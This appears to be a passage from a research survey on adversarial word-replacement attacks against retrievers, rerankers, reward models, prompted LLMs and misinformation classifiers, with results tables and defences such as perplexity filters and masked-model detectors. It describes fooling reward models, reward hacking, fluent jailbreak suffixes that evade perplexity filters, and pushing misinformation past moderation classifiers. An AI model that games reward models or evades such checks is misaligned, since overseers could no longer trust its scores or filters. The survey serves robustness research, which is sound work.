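A dense retriever ranks the passages in a collection by comparing each one's vector with the query's. A reranker takes the query and one passage together and returns a relevance score. This is slower, so search systems use rerankers only to reorder a retriever's best results. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and scores the response's quality. Developers use these scores to train chatbots.

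None of these models gives a label that an attack could flip, so Tamber and colleagues defined success by comparing scores:

- For the retriever, they edited passages that human assessors had judged irrelevant to a query. An attack succeeded if the edited passage ranked first in a collection of 8.8 million.
- For the reranker, the edited passage had to rank first among the retriever's top 100.
- For the reward model, they edited responses that a benchmark marks as worse than another response to the same prompt. An attack succeeded if the edited response outscored the better one.

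The attacks covered three passages for each of 97 queries and three responses for each of 100 prompts. The retriever was a version of BERT, the reranker was built on Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, and the reward model was built on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion.

The beam search kept 16 candidate texts, tried 16 changes to each, and scored all 256 results before the next step, for up to 512 steps. In one version of the attack, HotFlip's gradient score guided the choice of new tokens. In another, a masked language model proposed the new words or tokens. A third made "rudimentary" edits, such as misspelling, repeating and reordering words, without guidance from gradients or a masked model.

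The table gives success rates on models without adversarial training, with the average number of steps in a successful attack in brackets.

| Victim | HotFlip swaps | Masked-model swaps | Rudimentary edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 100% (16.2) | 100% (33.9) | 99.7% (62.7) |
| Reranker | 97.9% (61.8) | 93.8% (87.6) | 94.2% (122) |
| Reward model | 95.3% (93.8) | 99.3% (48.6) | 93.3% (97.9) |

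Nearly every attack succeeded, so the step counts are more informative than the success rates. HotFlip needed about half as many steps as masked-model swaps on the retriever and 30% fewer on the reranker. On the reward model, HotFlip needed almost twice as many steps as masked-model swaps and only slightly fewer than the unguided edits.

Tamber and colleagues conclude that researchers who test mainly with HotFlip and its descendant, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, may be focusing on the wrong attacks. Masked-model swaps and even very simple edits succeed about as consistently without needing the victim model's weights.

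### Why the gradient helps less on reward models

Differences in swap size could exaggerate the masked model's lead on the reward model. A masked-model swap can replace a whole word, while a HotFlip swap replaces one token, which may be only part of a word. But size alone can't explain the reversal, because masked-model swaps could also replace whole words on the retriever and the reranker, where they needed more steps than HotFlip.

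The gradient may also be a worse guide in larger models. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tested HotFlip's estimate on Gemma 2 2B, a language model close in size to the reward model, while searching for prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside the model. Among the gradient's top 1,024 tokens, higher-ranked tokens were hardly more likely to be improvements than lower-ranked ones, though they produced a disproportionate share of the largest gains. Many of the helpful tokens sampled from the model's own predictions had poor gradient scores.

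However, Tamber and colleagues' tests of another family of reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2, count against size as the main cause:

| Skywork reward model | HotFlip swaps | Masked-model swaps | Rudimentary edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 86.3% (230) | 95.0% (111) | 86.0% (198) |
| 3 billion | 68.3% (308) | 89.7% (180) | 57.3% (347) |
| 8 billion | 88.0% (166) | 93.7% (118) | 84.0% (215) |

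Masked-model swaps did better at every size, but HotFlip was closer on the largest model, where it needed 1.4 times as many steps, than on the smallest, where it needed 2.1 times as many. We would expect the opposite if the gradient became less useful as models grew. HotFlip was also ahead on the reranker, which is not much smaller than the smallest of these models.

The task is a more likely cause. In one of the printed examples, a passage about trees has to rank first for the query "is caffeine an narcotic". The passage needs words connected with caffeine, and gradient-based swaps can draw them from the whole vocabulary. A masked language model proposes words that suit a passage about trees, so its swaps can only shift the topic towards coffee gradually. A bad response to a prompt is usually on topic already, and words that fit its context may be the ones that raise its score.

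This would explain why HotFlip led on both search models and trailed on all four reward models. But the reward models were all built on Llama, while the reranker was built on Qwen, so the model family could matter too. Training the same base model for both tasks would separate the two explanations.

### Training against one kind of swap

Tamber and colleagues also trained the scoring models to resist attacks. For HotFlip training, they made one gradient-chosen change to each text in a batch and added a penalty whenever the change raised the score:

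penalty = w × max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²

Here s(x) is the score of the original text, s(x′) is the score of the altered text, and w sets the strength of the training. If a swap raises the score from 2.0 to 2.5, the penalty is 0.25w, and if it lowers the score, there is no penalty.

They trained other models on rudimentary edits or on PGD (projected gradient descent), which shifts the token embeddings slightly in the direction that raises the loss. The combined version used HotFlip swaps, rudimentary edits, PGD and texts with inserted sentences. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter reward model at medium strength:

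| Training | HotFlip swaps | Masked-model swaps | Rudimentary edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% (93.8) | 99.3% (48.6) | 93.3% (97.9) |
| HotFlip | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76.2) | 73.7% (226) |
| Rudimentary | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71.4) | 67.0% (256) |
| PGD | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (65.8) | 89.0% (148) |
| Combined | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83.1) | 62.7% (276) |

A developer who trained this model on HotFlip and tested it only with HotFlip would see the attack's success rate fall by 27 points and the number of steps nearly triple, so the model would look much safer. Yet an attacker using a masked language model, without access to the weights, would still succeed 97% of the time. BERT-Attack's retraining test couldn't have revealed such a gap, because it used the same attack before and after retraining. In Hou and colleagues' results, training on TextFooler's texts likewise protected the classifier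 far better against TextFooler than against BERT-Attack.

HotFlip training gave some protection against masked-model swaps, which needed 57% more steps to succeed. At the highest training strength, the success rate of masked-model swaps fell to 89.7% and their average number of steps rose to 140, while HotFlip's success rate fell to 42.0%. The stronger training hardly affected the model's ordinary accuracy, which averaged 62.8% on two benchmarks, compared with 63.3% without adversarial training.

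After medium-strength HotFlip training, masked-model swaps became the stronger attack on the reranker. HotFlip's success rate fell from 97.9% to 88.3%, while the rate for masked-model swaps fell only from 93.8% to 91.4%. On the retriever, both attacks still succeeded every time, but HotFlip needed about two more steps and masked-model swaps about one more.

None of these models was trained on masked-model swaps, so the results don't show whether such training would protect against HotFlip or how much of the remaining 97% it could remove.

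Other studies disagree about how far training against one attack protects a model from others. In tests on Bangla classifiers, *destroR* reports that training on one attack also lowered the success of others, and that training on all of them together worked best. But it gives figures only for adversarially trained models, without a matched test of undefended ones, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

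Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, found that training spam filters on some attacks protected them well against similar attacks, but much less against attacks that work differently, such as replacing letters with lookalike characters. They criticise the common practice of training and testing with the same attack. Their attacks weren't word swaps like BERT-Attack's, but defences against word swaps should also be tested on attacks they weren't trained on.

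Inserting an unrelated advertisement into a relevant passage raised the passage's reranker score in 21.1% of cases. HotFlip training did not reduce this rate (21.8%), but training on such insertions cut it to 0.2%.

### Hundreds of swaps and no need to keep the meaning

These attacks differ from those people judged in the surveys because the search did not have to preserve the original meaning. TextAttack's *Attack Recipes CommandLine Use* shows that the library's standard HotFlip attack constrains word similarity, part of speech and the number of changed words. Tamber and colleagues describe no such constraints for their search, and their printed examples change far too much to satisfy them.

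After 40 HotFlip swaps, the second half of the tree passage contained phrases such as "elusive roots handcuffs the beat". The HotFlip text for the reranker mixed English with Chinese and Russian. The masked-model version for the retriever took 113 swaps and was mostly recognisable sentences, but it included claims that tree roots "fracture the jaw" and that rats crave coffee. Tamber and colleagues didn't have people rate the texts, but they call the masked-model ones much more readable, and these examples support that.

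The model is clearly wrong when it ranks nonsense above a relevant passage. The altered texts therefore show that its scores are unreliable, even though the changes are too large for the texts to count as adversarial examples in the strict sense.

The masked-model results on reward models are less clear-cut. In one example, the rejected response was a guide to building a generator of racial slurs, and the better response was a refusal. After 195 masked-model swaps, the end of the guide warned that generating racist content is illegal and that sharing it is dangerous. The refusal was still better because the guide's first five steps remained, but some of the rise in the guide's score may have been deserved. That could have made masked-model swaps look more effective than they were. Tamber and colleagues raise a similar concern about their tests of single swaps, noting that some masked-model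 replacements may suit the text well enough that a slightly higher score isn't an error.

Gradient search can produce readable text. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) describes a gradient-guided attack on rerankers that also accounts for readability, and reports that its short, natural-sounding additions move an item up the ranking.

Attacks can also work with far fewer changes when the goal is easier. *One Word is Enough* (Karmakar, Saha and colleagues, 2026) inserted a single word close in meaning to the whole query and counted any rise in the ranking as a success. Putting the word at the start of the passage worked 57% of the time on a BERT reranker. Using the gradient to shortlist 20 positions and checking each one raised this to 91%, with an average USE similarity of 0.97. On a T5 reranker, the same method raised success only from 57% to 65%. The benefit of the gradient therefore varied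 between models here too, although some of the improvement must have come from checking 20 positions instead of one.

HotFlip's perfect score on the retriever also depends on the model and the goal. Li and colleagues used their faster version of HotFlip to write 50 passages, then tested them on queries not used in the search. At least one passage reached the top 20 for 99% of the queries on the retriever Contriever, compared with 12% on another retriever, DPR.

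### The effect of a smaller budget

The large search budget makes the models look weak, but a small one can make them look safer than they are. Tamber and colleagues showed this by attacking the retriever with rudimentary edits, before and after strong training on such edits:

| Search | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 versions, 8 changes each, 128 steps | 72.2% | 9.3% |
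| 16 versions, 16 changes each, 512 steps | 99.7% | 78.0% |

The training seems to have nearly solved the problem against the smaller search. The larger search, which can score 16 times as many altered texts (131,072 instead of 8,192), still succeeded on most of the passages after training. Tamber and colleagues didn't repeat this comparison for HotFlip and masked-model swaps. Judging by the step counts, a tight search limit would favour HotFlip on the retriever and masked-model swaps on the reward model.

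The budget also affects whether masked-model swaps are practical without the weights. At 256 texts per step, an average successful attack on the reward model scores about 12,400 texts, while BERT-Attack usually needed only a few hundred queries. A service that limits or charges for queries could make the larger search impractical.

To use HotFlip without the victim model's weights, an attacker would have to compute gradients on a stand-in model. *Led to Mislead* (2026) notes that such attacks on ranking models become less effective when the stand-in's architecture or training data differs from the victim's.

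### When a language model trains against a reward model

Developers train a chatbot by having it write responses, scoring them with a reward model and making high-scoring responses more likely. If the reward model gives high scores to bad text, the chatbot can learn to produce that text even without an outside attacker. Researchers call this reward hacking. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) write that the reward typically keeps rising while the real quality of the responses levels off or falls.

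In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to raise its score from the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, but scrambled its output tokens so that the reward model received only gibberish. The training used only the scores, not gradients from the reward model. In one version, all 800 test responses outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts, averaging 43.8 against 17.5. Random tokens averaged −3.4, so the reward model doesn't give gibberish high scores in general. The training had found particular patterns that it scores too highly. The researchers deliberately made the test extreme by also removing the usual penalty for drifting away from the original language model.

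Tamber and colleagues tested whether a more robust reward model helps in ordinary training. They trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one with an ordinary reward model and one with a reward model given the combined adversarial training. A separate language model judged the responses, preferring the second copy's in 46.3% of comparisons and the first copy's in 42.6%, with the rest tied. The difference is small but statistically significant, and the second copy also drifted less from the original model.

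## Word replacement against large language models

Greedy attacks need scores from the victim model to choose their word swaps. A prompted model, such as ChatGPT, receives an instruction and a text and answers in words. If the model runs on a company's servers, an attacker may see only that answer, not the scores. Each query also takes time and costs money. But the attacker can alter the instruction ("Classify this review as positive or negative") as well as the review.

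Attacking the instruction takes far more queries than attacking a single review, because the attacker must test each altered version on a whole set of texts to see whether it lowers the model's accuracy. In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) needed an average of about 100 passes through the test data to produce one altered instruction. They used 200 texts per task for ChatGPT on tasks such as sentiment analysis, which makes about 20,000 calls per instruction. They considered the search too expensive to run on GPT-4, so they tested GPT-4 with the instructions they had altered to fool ChatGPT.

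An attacker can save resources by running the search on a small model and using the altered instructions against a second model. The BERT-Attack instructions that did the most damage to Flan-T5-large (0.8 billion parameters) lowered ChatGPT's performance by 18% on average, while instructions altered against ChatGPT itself lowered it by 34%. The effects of the transferred instructions varied widely, and some even improved the second model's performance.

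### Altering the instruction

PromptRobust, first called PromptBench, is a benchmark of seven attacks on instructions for 13 datasets, including sentiment analysis, translation and mathematics. The attacks include BERT-Attack and TextFooler. Zhu and colleagues measured the relative loss of performance:

drop = 1 − (score with the altered instruction / score with the original instruction)

A fall in accuracy from 90% to 60% is therefore a drop of 33%. BERT-Attack caused an average drop of 33% and TextFooler 31%, compared with 17% to 21% for attacks that add typos. The paper's introduction gives a higher figure of 39% for word replacement, which doesn't match its results table. The averages also hide large differences between models:

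| Victim | Parameters | Drop, BERT-Attack | Drop, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 0.8 billion | 21% | 20% |
| Flan-UL2 | 20 billion | 16% | 14% |
| Vicuna | 13 billion | 84% | 80% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 13 billion | 74% | 68% |
| ChatGPT | not given | 34% | 32% |
| GPT-4 (instructions made for ChatGPT) | not given | 27% | 18% |

Vicuna and Llama 2 performed poorly even with the original instructions. Vicuna got 21% of the film review sentences right, and Llama 2 got 15% right on QNLI. Each task has only two labels, so guessing would get about half right, and these models must often have given answers that matched neither label. Their large drops probably reflect how easily they stopped following the required format, as well as any misunderstanding of the task. The other four models dropped by an average of about 25% under BERT-Attack.

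GPT-4 shows a similar problem in a test that altered both the instruction and the texts. It got 81.5% right with nothing altered, and 66.9% when the texts came from AdvGLUE, a collection already altered to fool models. When BERT-Attack had also altered the instruction, GPT-4 got 24.6% right overall and 0% on sentiment. To score 0%, it must have either reversed every label or, more likely, stopped giving answers that the scoring program accepted.

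Adding three worked examples to the instruction reduced the average drop across all seven attacks from about 33% to 21%. The examples probably help because they show the model the task and the answer format even when the instruction is garbled.

Five people compared 100 altered instructions with the originals and, on average, judged more than 85% of them to have the same meaning. They seem to have been lenient. One instruction they accepted contains the phrase "resolve the following mathematical answer along with", where the original had "question associated with". In another of the paper's examples, BERT-Attack changed "calculate the answer" to "calculate the sum". A model that correctly follows the new instruction will get the wrong result if the problem isn't about addition. When Zhu and colleagues excluded the instructions that people had rejected, the performance drop shrank only slightly,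 to 31% for BERT-Attack and 29% for TextFooler.

An outsider usually can't edit a developer's instructions. Zhu and colleagues present the attacks as a way to imitate the mistakes and odd wording of ordinary users, but the search looks for the most damaging wording. Its results are therefore closer to a worst case than to the effect of a typical mistake.

### Altering texts in misinformation detection

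People who spread false news have a reason to alter text that a classifier will judge. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) introduces BODEGA, a benchmark that covers biased news articles, propaganda, fact checking and rumours on Twitter. Each task has about 400 texts to attack. The models attacked are an LSTM, BERT, and the 2-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma. Gemma is a generative language model, but the researchers fine-tuned it as a classifier, so it returns a score that BERT-Attack can use just as it does when attacking BERT.

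The benchmark gives each altered text a score between 0 and 1:

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic score × character score

Confusion is 1 if the prediction changes and 0 if it doesn't. The semantic score comes from BLEURT, a model trained to judge how closely one sentence matches another in meaning. The character score falls as more letters change. The method avoids choosing a minimum similarity in advance, since a successful attack simply earns less if it damages the text more. These are averages over the four victims:

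| Texts | Attack | Success rate | Semantic score | Queries | BODEGA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | BERT-Attack | 90% | 0.63 | 910 | 0.56 |
| | TextFooler | 77% | 0.46 | 793 | 0.34 |
| Propaganda sentences | BERT-Attack | 72% | 0.69 | 76 | 0.46 |
| | TextFooler | 72% | 0.65 | 62 | 0.41 |
| Fact checking | BERT-Attack | 83% | 0.72 | 153 | 0.57 |
| | TextFooler | 70% | 0.70 | 110 | 0.46 |
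| Rumours | BERT-Attack | 62% | 0.42 | 860 | 0.25 |
| | TextFooler | 46% | 0.44 | 654 | 0.18 |

BERT-Attack had the highest BODEGA score of the eight attacks on every task except propaganda, where the genetic attack scored slightly higher but used 887 queries per sentence. Przybyła and colleagues left out BERT-Attack's method for handling words that BERT splits into pieces because it was too slow for long texts.

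In one successful attack, BERT-Attack took 26 tries to change "Despite the hysteria of the left" to "Given the hysteria of the left". The LSTM had classified the original sentence as propaganda with 95% confidence, but narrowly classified the altered one as acceptable. The swap changes the logic of the sentence but keeps the loaded phrase that makes it propaganda.

The researchers checked the 20 highest-scoring BERT-Attack texts for each task, all made to fool the LSTM. They judged that 66 of the 80 kept enough meaning for the original label to apply. The failures included 8 of the 20 rumours and 5 of the 20 fact-checking texts. In one fact-checking failure, the attack changed the date in a true claim about a 1986 film to 1987, which made the claim false, so the classifier's new label was correct. Because these were the highest-scoring texts against the weakest victim model, the share of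 valid texts among all successful attacks is probably lower.

BODEGA lets the attacker see scores and send unlimited queries. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that platforms currently reveal almost nothing about their automatic moderation, and that some services may strictly limit submissions. An attack that needs 910 queries for one article would be hard to carry out under such a limit. An attacker who knew the classifier's training data could train a substitute classifier and query that instead.

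Other researchers have since adopted the benchmark. The organisers of a 2024 competition used its score to rank attacks on BERT, RoBERTa and an LSTM, as *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* describes. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) used the benchmark with the same four kinds of victim model.

### Using stated confidence as a score

Even when a model's scores are hidden, an attacker can prompt it to give a confidence percentage with its answer. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) uses this percentage to guide an attack. Its version of TextFooler ranks words by the drop in stated confidence, rather than in a score, and then swaps in synonyms that lower the confidence further. An automatic similarity threshold limits the changes. The attack isn't directly designed to produce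 a wrong answer, but the paper also measures how often the answer changed.

The tests covered Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on general, medical and reasoning questions, with four ways of asking for confidence. Averaged over these settings, the attack lowered the stated confidence on 29% of questions. Confidence fell by 18.5 percentage points on those questions and by 5.8 points over all questions. The answer changed for 22% of the questions the model had originally got right and 35% of those it had got wrong.

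The attack lowered confidence on between 3.5% and 25% of questions when the models gave only an answer and a percentage, and on 43% to 65% when they rated each step of their reasoning. The models were also less confident before the attack when they rated each step. One of the four methods samples several answers at random and averages their confidence, so some of the changes under that method might have occurred without any word replacement.

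Altering the system prompt, which tells the model how to report confidence, had more effect than altering the question. For the two simplest ways of asking, the TextFooler version lowered average confidence by 5.9 points when it changed the system prompt and by about 2.8 when it changed the question (calculated from the full results). But successful attacks on the system prompt took 56 steps on average, far more than most attacks on questions.

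Lower confidence isn't always a mistake, because the model's confidence should fall if a synonym makes a medical question vaguer. The changed answers are better evidence of a weakness, provided the correct answer stays the same.

### Putting BERT's words into questions

*Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests word swaps proposed by BERT on nine models, including GPT-4o. It considers services that rewrite a user's request before answering it. The attack masks verbs and plural nouns and fills the gaps with BERT's predictions. At the end of each clause, it compares the altered text so far with the original. If the similarity is below 0.80, the attack moves towards words that BERT ranks higher, and if it is above 0.80, towards lower-ranked words. This rule needs no scores from the victim model.

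Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack succeeded on 82.5% of reading comprehension questions and 60.6% of mathematics problems that the model had originally answered correctly. BERT-Attack succeeded on 65.3% and 38.0%, and TextFooler on 78.6% and 35.3%. Zhang and colleagues followed the PromptBench procedure for this comparison.

Their most striking result is a 90.9% success rate against GPT-4 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The figure is unreliable. GPT-4 solved only 27.5% of the unaltered problems, far below its usual performance, which suggests a fault in the prompts or the scoring. The paper reports a sample of 1,000 questions per dataset, but all 18 GSM8K accuracies are multiples of 2.5%, as they would be with 40 questions. With that sample size, GPT-4 would have solved 11 problems before the attack and one after it. They also found that their rule for moving between candidates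 raised the success rate against GPT-4 from 36.4% to 90.9%, which would be an increase from 4 problems to 10.

GPT-4o's results were 68.4% on GSM8K but only 31.1% on a second set of mathematics problems, 20.2% on reading comprehension and 21.5% on questions that need several steps of everyday reasoning. Zhang and colleagues think that reasoning about numbers is more sensitive to small changes in wording. Alternatively, the swaps may change the correct answer more often. Replacing "gives" with "takes" in a word problem can turn a subtraction into an addition, and Chiang and Lee found that a similarity threshold can't reliably block such reversals.

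### Training BERT to attack a particular victim

BERT-Attack takes the same candidate words from BERT whichever victim model it attacks. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains BERT to propose words that fool a particular model. Its test tasks included natural language inference, where the victims were BERT classifiers rather than prompted models. But the attack needs no gradients from the victim, so it could in principle work on any model that returns a score.

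The researchers kept most of BERT fixed and trained only the last part, which turns its internal vectors into word predictions. This part has about 0.6 million of the model's 109.5 million parameters. Training works as follows:

1. The attacker replaces tokens at random positions with samples from BERT's predictions.
2. The victim returns its probability for the correct label, and the attacker records the reward, C(y | x) − C(y | x′), where C is that probability, x is the original text and x′ is the altered one.
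3. The attacker adjusts BERT to make the sampled tokens more likely in proportion to the reward.

The reward for a swap is the drop in the victim's probability for the correct label, so a drop from 0.9 to 0.4 gives a reward of 0.5. The method uses reinforcement learning and needs gradients only from the attacker's own BERT. To attack a new text, it ranks the tokens by importance, picks the top three and tries up to 40 candidates for each. As in earlier tests, it altered only the hypothesis.

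| Dataset | Attack | Accuracy after | Queries | USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | RL-ATTACK | 2.0% | 13 | 0.65 |
| | Same attack, untrained BERT | 5.7% | 18 | 0.60 |
| | BERT-Attack | 5.7% | 16 | 0.40 |
| MNLI, familiar kinds of text | RL-ATTACK | 0.9% | 15 | 0.70 |
| | Same attack, untrained BERT | 3.0% | 14 | 0.58 |
| | BERT-Attack | 7.9% | 19 | 0.55 |
| MNLI, new kinds of text | RL-ATTACK | 0.8% | 16 | 0.73 |
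| | Same attack, untrained BERT | 2.1% | 32 | 0.63 |
| | BERT-Attack | 7.0% | 24 | 0.53 |

The comparison with untrained BERT is the most informative because only the training differs. The trained version left fewer than half as many correct answers, but the untrained version had already left very few. The comparison with BERT-Attack is less reliable. BERT-Attack's accuracy and similarity figures on the first MNLI set match those that Li and colleagues published in 2020 for their own classifier, so Chen and colleagues probably copied them. On SNLI, Li and colleagues reported an accuracy of 7.4%. The 5.7% given here may be a mistake, since untrained BERT has the same figure.

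The query counts leave out training, during which the attacker queries the victim repeatedly. Chen and colleagues consider this a minor concern because they trained against cheap models on their own machines. For a hosted model that charges per query, it could be the largest cost. The method also needs the victim's probabilities, whereas four attacks in the same results table need only the chosen label. Those four used 1,000 queries each to reach accuracies between 1.3% and 2.9%.

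Chen and colleagues checked meaning only with USE. Their reward could include similarity, but they gave it a weight of zero in the final version. They also acknowledge that nothing in the attack enforces correct grammar. Some of the attack's changes aren't word replacements. In one example, it replaced the full stop after "people" with the letter "g", giving "peopleg", and the classifier's answer changed from entailment to neutral. Readers would take that for a typo, so the example is valid, but a spelling checker would catch it.

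### Whether larger models resist better

Przybyła and colleagues conclude that classifiers built on newer large models are usually more vulnerable than older ones, and they report attacks on Gemma up to 27% more successful than those on BERT. The 27% figure is for fact checking, when they attacked only misinformation the classifier had correctly flagged. The pattern was different when they attacked all the texts and counted any changed prediction. The table gives the BODEGA score of the best attack in each case, and a higher score means a more vulnerable model.

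| Texts | BERT, flagged texts | Gemma 7B, flagged texts | BERT, all texts | Gemma 7B, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Propaganda sentences | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Fact checking | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Rumours | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Gemma was more vulnerable on three of the four tasks for flagged texts, which matter most to someone trying to get misinformation past a filter. Over all texts, it was clearly less vulnerable on two tasks and slightly more vulnerable on the other two. It was much harder to fool on news articles in both cases.

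Zhang and colleagues' results allow comparisons within families of prompted models. These are their attack's success rates on the smaller and then the larger model:

| Family | GSM8K | MathQA | Reading comprehension | Everyday reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 and 70 billion | 57%, 89% | 46%, 17% | 10%, 43% | 2%, 25% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 and 14 billion | 50%, 78% | 81%, 40% | 6%, 1% | 34%, 20% |
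| Gemma 2, 9 and 27 billion | 40%, 86% | 52%, 81% | 20%, 14% | 10%, 7% |

The larger model was less vulnerable in six of the 12 comparisons and more vulnerable in the other six, including all three on GSM8K, where the figures are least reliable. Without GSM8K, it was less vulnerable in six of nine.

In PromptRobust, the larger versions of Llama 2 Chat were usually more accurate under attack than the smaller ones. But Flan-T5-large, the smallest model attacked, lost less of its performance than ChatGPT did. Zhu and colleagues suggest that how developers fine-tune a model may matter more than its size.

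Random edits that swapped, moved or removed words lowered stated confidence by about 10 points on average in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but by only 4.7 in the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o had similar drops of 5.1 and 4.8 points.

The newest models in these comparisons, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, came out in 2024, so the results may not hold for models released in 2026. Tests on stronger models would also be easier to interpret. If a model answers nearly every unaltered question correctly, most of its errors on altered questions would come from the word replacements.

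## Detecting and resisting altered text

A company that runs a classifier or search engine can check each text for alterations before acting on the model's output. Fluent attacks such as BAE have an advantage against filters that measure only how predictable a text is, because their replacement words make the text read less oddly. They have much less of an advantage against detectors that look for individual words that don't fit, although the main tests of those detectors used attackers who didn't know about them.

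### How a perplexity filter works

A perplexity filter flags any text whose perplexity is above a threshold. The defender sets the threshold using clean text, so the method needs no examples of attacks.

Suppose the tokens of a clean 20-token review have an average negative log-probability of 4. The review's perplexity is then e⁴, or about 55. The defender sets the threshold at 150 because nearly all clean reviews score lower. The table uses invented numbers to show how several changes affect perplexity, assuming they have no effect on neighbouring words.

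| Text | Tokens | Average | Perplexity | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean review | 20 | 4.00 | 55 | No |
| One plausible replacement (7 instead of 4) | 20 | 4.15 | 63 | No |
| One very odd replacement (12 instead of 4) | 20 | 4.40 | 81 | No |
| 20 unrelated tokens added (10 each) | 40 | 7.00 | 1,097 | Yes |
| The same 20 tokens added to a 200-token review | 220 | 4.55 | 94 | No |

One replacement changes only one of the 20 numbers in the average, so even a very odd word leaves the review below the threshold. Adding a string of unrelated tokens pushes a short review far above the threshold but affects a long review's average less. Some filters therefore check short windows of text. A ten-token window inside the added string has a perplexity of about 22,000 however long the review is, while a window containing the odd replacement reaches only about 122.

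Perplexity is also a poor measure of whether an edit changes a sentence's meaning. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured a GPT-2 perplexity of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". A filter with a threshold of 500 would flag the harmless typo but miss the change from "good" to "bad".

### What perplexity filters catch

These filters work well on text from gradient searches that ignore fluency. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested them on 20-token strings that Greedy Coordinate Gradient had added to chatbot requests, in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a set of unaltered requests. The plain filter missed at most 1% of the altered requests on any of five models, and one that scored ten-token windows missed none.

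The plain filter also flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed one about 9%. Jain and colleagues considered this too many to reject outright, and suggested passing flagged requests to other defences. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) also found false alarms a serious problem, but largely solved it with a classifier that used both the text's length and its perplexity.

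Jain and colleagues then tested an attacker who knows about the filter and adds perplexity to the loss. With a weight of 0.1 on perplexity, ten-token strings succeeded 52% of the time, and 32% passed the windowed filter. Larger weights made the attack ineffective. They concluded that the search couldn't produce fluent text and fool the model at the same time.

Earlier gradient attacks produced unnatural text because of the search method they used. *AutoDAN* (2023) then introduced a gradient attack that writes fluent text. A filter would have had to flag over 90% of ordinary prompts to bring the attack's success rate below 60%.

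*Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (Song, Rush and Shmatikov, 2020) showed that gradient searches could get past filters that remove improbable text. The searches generated texts that a model wrongly rated as similar to an unrelated text. Across five datasets, a threshold that caught 90% of HotFlip's texts removed only 1.5% to 4.6% of real texts. When the paper's own search also favoured text to which a language model assigned high probability, catching 90% of its texts meant removing 14% to 95% of real texts.

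Fluency made the attack weaker on some tasks. In document search, the fluent texts lifted 12% of irrelevant articles into the top ten, compared with 50% for texts written without regard to fluency. Another version lowered its perplexity by filling part of the text with repeated common words, such as "to to to to". Such repetition is predictable, but no person would write it, so passing a perplexity filter doesn't prove that a text is fluent.

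Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) likewise reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable tokens, but poorly against readable ones. It also warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and could cause false alarms.

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on fluent documents planted in collections that a chatbot searches. It reports the AUC, the chance that a random planted document has a higher perplexity than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.55 and 0.76 on two general collections. It was 0.20 on financial texts, where the planted documents were usually more predictable than the real ones. In *Someone Hid It* (2026), an attack on document search raised perplexity, but most of the altered documents still had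 lower perplexity than the 100 highest-perplexity originals in collections of about 50,000.

*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-2 perplexity filter, set to flag 10% of clean texts, on word replacement attacks against BERT classifiers. The filter caught 70% of TextFooler's texts on AG News and 40% to 44% on the longer IMDB and Yelp reviews, where a few odd words have less effect on overall perplexity. It caught only 18% to 24% of BAE's texts, not much more than the 10% that random flagging would catch.

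A filter can also test each word by deleting it and checking how far the perplexity falls. *LinkPrompt* (2024) used this method on universal triggers and removed any word whose deletion lowered perplexity by more than a set amount. The filter usually reduced the success of triggers designed to sound natural less than that of ordinary ones, and it could badly damage the classifier's accuracy.

### Masking words and restoring them

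Defenders, like attackers, can use a masked language model to replace words. Replacing the words an attack inserted with more typical ones tends to restore the original prediction, while replacing words in clean text usually leaves the prediction unchanged.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, built two detectors on this difference. The simpler one, MLMD, masks every word in turn. GradMLMD saves time by skipping most of them:

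1. It runs the text through the victim and computes the gradient of the loss for the predicted class at every word.
2. It keeps the 30% of words with the largest gradients.
3. It masks each of these words separately and has RoBERTa propose three words for the gap.
4. It submits each restored text to the victim and counts how many receive a different prediction.
5. It divides that count by three times the number of words in the text, and flags the text if the result is above a threshold.

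For a 20-word review, GradMLMD masks six words and creates 18 restored texts. If nine of them change the prediction, the score is 9/60, or 0.15. Clean texts mostly score close to zero. On a 43-word news item, GradMLMD submits 39 restored texts to the victim model, while MLMD submits 129.

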